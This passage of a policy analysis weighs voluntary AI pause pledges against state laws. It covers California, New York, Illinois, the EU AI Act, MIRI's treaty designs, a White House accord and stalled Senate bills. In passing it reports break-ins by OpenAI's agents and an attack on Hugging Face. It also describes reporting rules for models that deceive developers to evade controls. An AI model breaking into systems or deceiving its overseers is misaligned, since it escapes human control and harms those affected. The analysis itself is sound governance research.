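| Number of actors | Several research groups at first | 130 to 160 firms in the 1990s | 26 companies in about 2010 | Three companies set recent records, with about a dozen close behind |
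| Commercial stakes | Low at first, rising quickly | Moderate cost of cleaning up | High, but with limited competition | Very high, with intense competition |
| Visibility of cheating | Low in the laboratory, higher on publication | Low, though emissions were public | High to inspectors and peers | Low for training and internal use |
| State sanction | None at first, then loss of funding | None for breaking the codes | The regulator could close a plant | Mostly disclosure rules so far |

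Frontier AI has few developers, at least among the companies that set records, and small numbers also helped INPO and the biologists. These companies partly share a fate, as nuclear operators do, because a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them. On the other conditions, frontier AI looks more like the chemical industry. The stakes are higher, and the penalties for cheating are probably smaller than what a developer could gain by it.

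The National Commission's doubts about copying INPO for oil companies apply to AI as well. The Commission pointed out that the nuclear industry used a few known designs at fixed sites, while oil companies kept moving to new places and new technology. The oil companies also worried that inspectors borrowed from rivals would learn their secrets. AI developers change their products faster than oil companies do and guard their methods at least as closely.

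INPO also differs in whom it stops. A shutdown falls on the worst-run plant, and the other companies have strong reasons to want it. An AI pause would usually fall first on the developer with the most capable model. Its rivals might welcome the pause too, but they would stand to gain from it, so their support would do little to reassure the leader.

### The best case for acting before the law

The moratorium is the strongest evidence that restraint can work without prior law. A letter from eleven scientists stopped a type of research around the world two years before any official guidelines existed. Legislators could hardly have moved as fast, and a law written in 1974 might have been hard to relax once the danger proved small. In the same letter, the scientists asked the government's National Institutes of Health to set up an advisory committee. Their restraint gave officials a model for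 the rules and time to write them.

AI companies could copy much of this. The leading few could agree to halt one specific activity, such as training runs above a certain size, and set a date to decide together what happens next. Each would lose little ground to the others. The moratorium lasted seven months, which is between the low and high estimates of the American lead over China. If the higher estimates are right, a halt of that length might not erase that lead.

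AI developers could also borrow from INPO by having their engineers inspect one another's companies. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Private businesses could impose some of the penalties. An insurer might charge more to cover a developer that failed an inspection, or a cloud company might refuse to rent it chips. However, the nuclear insurer had a strong reason to be strict because its members would share the cost of an accident, whereas a cloud company makes money when developers train more.

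Participants would also need some protection from being worse off for speaking up. Berg said in a television interview in March 1977, after nearly three years of public controversy, that calling for the pause had been right at the time. But he did not know whether he would do it again, according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute. He had risked his peace of mind and some of his research, whereas the head of an AI company who called for a similar halt would risk the company's place in the market.

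## What state powers would add to a pledge

A funding agency turned the biologists' restraint into rules, and a regulator backed the nuclear industry's inspections. Similarly, three American states and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that give AI companies' safety policies some legal force, though a federal bill failed in September 2026. Only the California and EU laws apply so far, and none of the four expressly lets an official order a developer to stop training a model.

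### Laws that hold companies to their own policies

California's act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

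The duty to comply matters most for a pause commitment. If a company's framework promises a pause at some threshold and the company continues anyway, the state's Attorney General can sue. But the act lets the company decide what to promise, so a framework with no conditions for stopping is lawful. Precise promises also carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording loose.

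The company can also change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A weaker rule could therefore apply for a month before outsiders learned of it. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement need only give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this requirement is weaker than a licence. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

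Illinois went further on checking when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making the state the first to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties begin a year later. Under the engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents and reports each year on whether the company has substantially complied. The company chooses its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

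| Law | Status in December 2026 | Must a company follow its own framework? | May it rewrite it? | Maximum penalty | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Yes | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
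| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | Yes, from 2028 | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Signatories of the Code commit to it | Yes, but it must keep risks acceptable | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, with no express power over training |

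The American acts add to other laws instead of replacing them, so a state might find grounds under those other laws for a court order against a developer. But apart from penalties, the only court orders that California's act itself provides for are those protecting employees from retaliation.

### What the fines would deter

A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even for the smallest company subject to the main duties, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than a day's revenue. The maximum European fine is about 11 days' revenue. A company that saw a 20 per cent chance of paying it would face an expected cost of about two days' revenue, and would still have reason to continue if it stood to gain more than that.

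Laws, like pledges, can get weaker when companies object to the cost. California's legislature cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York's legislature also cut its maximum fines by 90 per cent before its law took effect, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

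A lawsuit would still hurt a company beyond the fine. It would add an official accusation to what might otherwise be a dispute between the company and its critics, which might matter to customers or investors. The acts also forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that quietly ignored its pause commitment would thus have to admit it or risk breaking the law a second time.

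### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to creating, implementing and updating a framework that keeps systemic risks acceptable (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A company can rewrite its framework, but the law still requires it to manage the risk.

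A framework built on the Code can include something close to a pause commitment. METR's example, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), allows development, release or use to proceed only when the corresponding risk is deemed acceptable. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta had not signed by May 2026, so it could expect more requests for information.

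*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph describes escalating steps in which the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model directly, with access to its source code if necessary, and then require changes. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act (European Commission), those changes can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, or mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

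The Commission has drawn attention to the last of these. After the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

A recall removes a model from the European market, but the developer could go on training it, using it internally and selling it elsewhere. The Commission might argue that a pause in training counts as a mitigation measure, but Article 93 doesn't mention such a pause, and a company would probably contest that interpretation.

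The Commission also has few people to do the work, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if those fail. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

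Three months later the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also summarises an open letter in which several research and campaigning groups objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about computing power. Until it does, a European regulator will have much the same trouble as any other outsider telling whether a company has crossed a threshold.

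### What a state-run stop would consist of

The most detailed designs for a halt come from MIRI, which wants one and so has an interest in showing that it could work. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments lacked the political will for a halt but should build an off switch so that they had the option (openparliament.ca).

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) listed 35 measures that a halt might need and rated how ready the technology was for each. Fifteen faced no technological hurdle, twelve needed significant effort, and eight lacked even working prototypes. Tracking shipments of new chips faced no technological hurdle, but chips that could report their own location or enforce limits on their own use had no working prototypes. Most of the plans it examined rely on at least some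 of the eight measures without prototypes.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn such measures into a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The prohibition would start at a hundredth of the threshold in California's act. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow.

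To enforce those limits, the coalition would locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced Nvidia chips, called H100s, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many university laboratories and small companies as well as frontier developers.

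The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴), and soon afterwards a developer could train it without telling anyone. The restrictions might affect thousands or tens of thousands of researchers.

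Scher and colleagues believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They expect a halt might have to last decades.

### Which functions a pledge can supply

Pledges alone can supply some of what a halt needs from developers. Companies with frontier safety policies have already drafted capability thresholds and trained staff to test for them. They have also had some practice at stopping, as when OpenAI halted the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. A government that ordered a halt would depend on those staff to shut down training safely and secure the model weights, and it would be much better off if their companies had rehearsed.

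Capability thresholds also keep working as algorithms improve, because they test what a model can do, while the treaty's limits on computing become less protective every year. A state could reasonably adopt the companies' thresholds and use the computing limit as a backstop that is easier to check.

The table compares the other functions. Its middle column draws on the ratings by Barnett and colleagues.

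| Function | State of the technology in 2025 | What pledges can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Ready for tracking shipments, without prototypes for chips that report their location | Partly: signatories' own inventories |
| Monitoring large training runs | Ready for controls at data centres, without prototypes for controls inside chips | Partly: signatories' own records |
| Inspection | Ready for outside tests of models, less so for auditors inside companies | Largely, where the company consents |
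| Legal orders | Depends on law | Not at all |
| Sanctions | Depends on law and diplomacy | Not at all against outsiders |
| Assurance between states | Depends on chip location, monitoring and inspection | Not at all |

#### Chips and training runs

A developer can publish an inventory of its chips or let an evaluator see it. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since some owners would refuse and the willing ones wouldn't trust each other. They add that the danger comes from the absolute number of undeclared chips. If the world had ten million advanced chips and companies declared 95 per cent of them, the undeclared half a million would be over 30,000 times the number that the treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored.

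An evaluator can watch for large training runs in a signatory's computing schedules, but a developer that has signed nothing will not give an evaluator access. Governments can instead require chip makers and data centre operators to report who their customers are, which reveals large users whether or not those users want to take part.

#### Inspection

Inspection is the state power that pledges come closest to matching, because a company can give embedded evaluators as much access as any state inspector would have. But only a state inspector can return after the company stops cooperating.

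A state can also protect people who talk to inspectors, but California's protection is narrow. Its act covers employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not mention outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak believed he lost his job at OpenAI because of contact with this kind of evaluator.

The state also might not learn of a warning sign. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. But an incident that causes no death, injury or catastrophic damage counts only if a model deceived its developer to evade controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in doing so showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little financial damage, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under that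 definition.

#### Orders and sanctions

A law could stop companies that haven't made a pledge. This is the most important thing it would add, even if only one country passed it. In September, Anthropic led OpenAI by about three weeks, while American companies as a group led Chinese ones by at least four months. A law that stopped every American developer at once would let them pause for as long as the national lead allowed, without worrying that another American company would overtake them.

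Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, it might be a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up. A longer halt would need sanctions against countries that stayed outside it. The draft treaty starts with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then adds diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and allows stronger action to disrupt a dangerous project. Companies can't take these measures, and few people would want them to try.

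#### Assurance between states

Companies in rival countries could agree to admit the same evaluator, which might convince each that the other had stopped. But neither could promise that its government wasn't running a secret project. Scher and colleagues count covert state projects among the main ways their treaty could fail. Governments will therefore want assurance from each other, and only they can open military and intelligence facilities to inspection or accept inspectors on their territory.

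### Objections to relying on states

Governments, like developers, can defect from a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide, and rates the risks of war and of losing control of AI in that scenario as high. A government with a chip register and the means to control data centres could use both to run such a project as well as to stop one.

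Existing law gives some reason for the worry. California's act excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A state legislature may have had little choice about this, but a government is unlikely to regulate a race impartially when it wants to win. The objection counts against trusting any one government, but it gives little support for relying on pledges instead, because a company's promise to pause wouldn't restrain its government either.

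Verification between rivals is also unproven. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to chips, because the devices that might replace inspectors don't exist yet. Forbidden research would be even harder to check for, since a few researchers with a good idea leave much less evidence than a data centre does. Inspectors would have to depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to predict how well these methods would work. But a pledge between rivals would have to rely on the same methods with less access, so the doubt applies at least as strongly to a pledge.

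The risk of abuse is a better argument for pledges, because a company that pauses its own work gains no power over anyone else. The measures that Barnett and colleagues list include tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers and monitoring their computers. A government could turn such powers against critics, or keep them after the danger from AI had passed.

MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because if a private company built and controlled superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would be in charge of the most powerful technology in existence. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. MIRI's comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and controllable, but its own ratings are less favourable to a halt than its reply. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of a harmful and lasting political order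 as medium both under an off switch followed by a halt and under light regulation.

Finally, state powers take a long time to build. The AI Act began to take effect in August 2024, but the Commission only got its enforcement powers over general-purpose models two years later. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030, more than four times as many as the evaluation unit had this summer. METR recently measured that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years.

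The delay in setting up state powers is a serious weakness, but waiting won't fix it. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments should start tracking chips soon because the task gets harder as more chips spread. Meanwhile, if a model crossed a dangerous threshold next month, most places would have to rely on its developer choosing to stop.

### Pledges that become binding

A company can make a pledge now and arrange for it to become legally binding later. Article 93 of the EU AI Act already allows a version of this. If, during talks with the Commission, a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its behaviour.

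The arrangement lets the developer propose measures that its engineers can carry out, and once the Commission accepts them, the developer can't drop them by amending its own policy. Its weakness is that the developer writes the offer, and a small, overworked office might accept a vague one. Nobody has yet tested whether an offer could include stopping a training run.

Developers could also make pledges that take effect only once their rivals have made the same ones. For example, six developers could each promise to halt at a common threshold, with no promise binding until all six have signed. The first to sign would then not risk halting alone, which removes a large part of the difficulty in an assurance game. Each would still have to trust the others to comply afterwards. If they wrote the promise into their legal frameworks, California's Attorney General could sue any company within the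 state's jurisdiction that broke it.

Two changes to the law would make that threat more credible. Legislators could require six months' notice before a company weakens a condition for stopping, so that it couldn't remove the promise just as it neared the threshold. They could also tie the fine to revenue, as the EU does. Neither change would require officials to decide which capabilities are dangerous. But a company could avoid both by never making the promise, unless the law also required every framework to include a condition for stopping.

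A developer could instead pledge to stop once the United States and China agreed to a halt, or once a law required one. Since the company would have to obey the law anyway, such a pledge is useful only if it includes preparations that begin now. The draft treaty allows for transparency and confidence-building measures before any prohibition, and companies could take some of these without waiting for a treaty. They could record where each of their chips is, keep training logs in a form that an inspector could check, and rehearse a shutdown with officials watching.

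## Whether pledges are politically cheaper and whether they delay law

The main political attraction of pledges is that companies can make preparations like these without persuading a legislature. In 2026 the leading AI companies made several new promises while the American Congress considered laws on the same subject. Congress passed none of those laws before leaving for the November elections. The year is therefore a rough test of whether pledges are easier to get than laws and whether they make laws less likely.

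### Why a pledge is easier to get

A pledge needs consent only from the companies that make it. A federal law needs a majority in each house of Congress, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. A treaty with China would need approval from two thirds of the Senate and from the Chinese government.

Pledges are also faster than laws. METR's evaluators were working inside Anthropic about a month after the company promised to admit them, whereas the European Commission waited two years for its enforcement powers. A company can correct a badly drawn threshold at its next board meeting, while a legislature may leave one in force for years.

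A pledge also does not require a government to watch anyone. Under MIRI's designs for a halt, officials would register chips and keep track of key researchers, which many legislators would resist regardless of their views on AI. They would not have that objection to evaluators who work inside a company at its invitation.

But a pledge avoids opposition largely because it doesn't bind anyone who objects. It puts no limit on Moonshot or DeepSeek, for example. A law is harder to pass partly because it also binds companies that never agreed to it.

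Pledges also become politically harder when companies make them together. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to slow development could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is true of OpenAI's work on its own models, but a developer in an assurance game needs to know that its rivals will stop too, and a joint promise to stop might well need the government's permission.

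Pledges that companies work out with officials can also escape the public scrutiny that a law would get, since Congress has to publish its bills. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end confusion about how it would treat frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers.

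### What the employees asked for

By then, many of the people who would have to carry out a pause had asked for the government's help. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automating AI research might speed up development until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories wanted "the option to buy time" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

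Like MIRI, the signatories wanted governments to build the means to restrain AI development before deciding whether to use them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and pacing is much milder than the halt MIRI envisions.

Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They based their case on the claim that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. This is good evidence of how insiders see a unilateral pause, though the view is convenient for their employers because it makes slowing down the government's job.

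John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought that the effort would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse.

The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two countries can use it to warn each other but not to verify whether the other has slowed down, so it provides only a small part of what the employees requested.

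### The September call for pacing

On Saturday 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the threat AI posed to humanity, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
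3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compared to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

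A company can take only the first of these steps by itself. Even for that step, Amodei asked governments to require other developers to match Anthropic. The industry's best-known advocate of voluntary restraint was therefore using a pledge to argue for state action.

Dario Amodei's rivals agreed quickly. Berkowitz recorded that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman endorsed pacing at half past twelve and Hassabis at seven that evening, though Hassabis said the details needed to be worked out. Altman also said that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators.

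David Sacks, the former Trump administration official, was unconvinced and challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or else a stunt for the election season. Regulatory capture means companies steering regulation to serve their own interests, for example by securing rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

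Sacks's challenge had some force, because no law stops a developer from slowing down by itself. Anthropic partly met it in November, when it postponed training its next model. But refusing would not have proved bad faith, because a company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still be unwilling to act alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk (for xAI), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to lunch at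 the White House that day, but Amazon did not sign.

The accord is two pages long, one of them for signatures. It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
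- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to follow the steps in any case.

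Those terms don't require a company to stop, pause or delay anything. They include no capability threshold, so the accord isn't an if-then commitment. The provision closest to requiring a halt is the duty to fix problems, which a company could meet while it continued training. The accord is weaker on halting development than the Seoul commitments of 2024, whose signatories promised that in extreme cases they would not develop a model. It is firmer than Seoul on audits and board oversight, but covers only American companies.

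Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. When asked about misuse of AI, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive their customers and so might be the agency best placed to act on a broken public promise.

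Wang and colleagues scored companies on the Biden-era commitments and found a patchy record, which suggests that companies will keep similar promises unevenly. The new accord's outside auditors could improve compliance if they publish their findings, but the companies did not promise that the auditors would do so.

Even the signatories disagreed about how much they had done. Zuckerberg and Amodei each called the accord a start, while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Two weeks earlier, Sacks had demanded that the companies slow down to prove their sincerity, but the agreement he was now celebrating did not slow any of them.

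### What Congress considered instead

The Senate had a chance to pass a binding law on the day of the accord. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to adopt safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

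Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill, but he expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

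A single objection is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. In objecting, Cruz said that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he preferred a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and described AI as a race with China.

Warner's bill was one of several that made no headway. Earlier in September, the Senate had blocked Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. Kennedy had also tried to advance his bill by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders went much further and pushed for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. His proposal came closest to the halt that MIRI wants.

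Senate negotiators had meanwhile drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This was apparently the bill Cruz had been negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Could it stop a model? | Position by early October |
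|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's ban | A pause, and a ban on the most advanced AI | Yes | Not law |
| Kennedy's bill | An emergency "kill switch" | Yes, as the name implies | Blocked in the Senate |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care, in place of state laws | Yes, by blocking unsafe models | No bipartisan agreement |
| Warner's bill | Safety plans, enforceable standards and access before release | Possibly, through its standards | Blocked in the Senate |
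| White House accord | Four layers of controls and audits | No | Signed |

Six companies signed the only proposal in the table that could not stop anything. This is strong evidence that pledges are easier to secure politically than laws, and that they are easier because signatories promise less. Nobody has tried to get the same companies to sign a joint promise to halt at a set threshold, so we don't know how politically difficult that would be.

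### Amodei's principles for a law

In November Amodei offered what he called an early outline of a possible law, based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

The first three would mainly give outsiders more information about what a company is doing. State laws already require some of this disclosure, or soon will. The other two would restrict development itself, which no American law does. The speed limit would include the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants. But Amodei opposed a pause, so even a Congress that adopted his whole outline might not give the government the power to order one.

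Lifland objected that the essay did not go far enough. Sacks made his charge of regulatory capture in September, before Amodei set out these principles, but the charge is still worth testing against them. A large company can spread the fixed cost of an audit or a team of evaluators over far more revenue than a small one can, so those duties could protect the leaders. State laws reduce that problem by applying their main duties only to larger developers. A wait before using a new model would hurt the companies with the best models most, because it would give their competitors time to catch up. The effect of a shared limit on pace is harder to judge, because it might slow the leaders or preserve their lead.

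Capture is therefore a reasonable worry about some of the principles but a poor explanation for others. A rule also isn't bad just because a company supports it out of self-interest. Legislators should ask whom the rule would burden and whether it would reduce the danger, and they can answer both questions without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

### Signs that pledges prepare the ground for law

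If pledges help bring about laws, we would expect legislators to borrow from them and the companies that made them to support turning them into law. There is evidence of both. California, New York and Illinois all put the basic form of a frontier safety policy into law and added a duty to follow it.

OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework* on 2 June, the week Altman met congressional leaders. It lists the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House among the "building blocks" for a national system. Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the company proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. A company might prefer this approach only because it already follows the state rules, but its support still makes a federal law easier to pass.

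The idea of embedded evaluators spread quickly. Anthropic adopted them on 12 September, and Altman promised to follow within days. By the end of the month, six companies had signed up to outside assessment, and on 30 November Amodei proposed a legal requirement. He calls this sort of influence a "race to the top", in which companies copy a responsible practice because it attracts staff and customers. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic.

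However, the accord contains a weaker version of the idea. Amodei wanted evaluators with employee-like access, but the accord calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the company's controls work.

The pause commitment has carried over into law the least, since state laws let companies leave it out of their frameworks. The Senate draft would have gone further by letting officials block a model. Its negotiators may have been encouraged by seeing companies withhold models themselves, but the draft followed a summer of alarming incidents, which are at least as likely to explain it.

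### Signs that they relieve the pressure

If pledges instead relieve the pressure for law, we would expect politicians to cite them as a reason not to legislate, and some did. After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and made no commitment to a bill. When reporters asked Trump why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Basu concluded that the accord had made self-regulation Washington's formal response to the recent run of safety failures.

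Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would really regulate themselves. According to Duball, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, similarly argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

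But the order of events makes it hard to blame the accord for the failure of legislation in September:

- By 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, senators were already disagreeing about how far a bill should go, as Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported.
- On 15 September PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington.
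- On 16 September Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the elections had all but gone.
- Early on 29 September, hours before the signing, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that Cruz and Klobuchar's negotiations had come to a standstill.

Cruz also objected to Warner's bill before the White House released the accord, and Roll Call's summary of his reasons includes nothing about company promises. The accord probably gave a better excuse to politicians who already opposed a law. It might still have reduced support for the bill if the Senate had held an ordinary vote.

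Amodei's September essay may have added to the pressure for law rather than delayed it. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that three days after the essay appeared, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. The hacking incidents and the researcher's resignation had already alarmed legislators, so the essay was at most part of the cause. Still, Amodei asked for legislation alongside his pledge, whereas the accord's signatories left legislation for later. A pledge is probably much more likely to displace law if politicians can present it as a complete solution.

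### How much delay a pledge is worth

An accord can remove only as much chance of legislation as there was to begin with. If Congress had a 10 per cent chance of passing a strong law before the elections, the accord can have lowered that chance by at most 10 percentage points, even if it ended the effort. It could do more damage later. If the next Congress had a 60 per cent chance of acting and the accord reduced that by a quarter, the loss would be 15 points.

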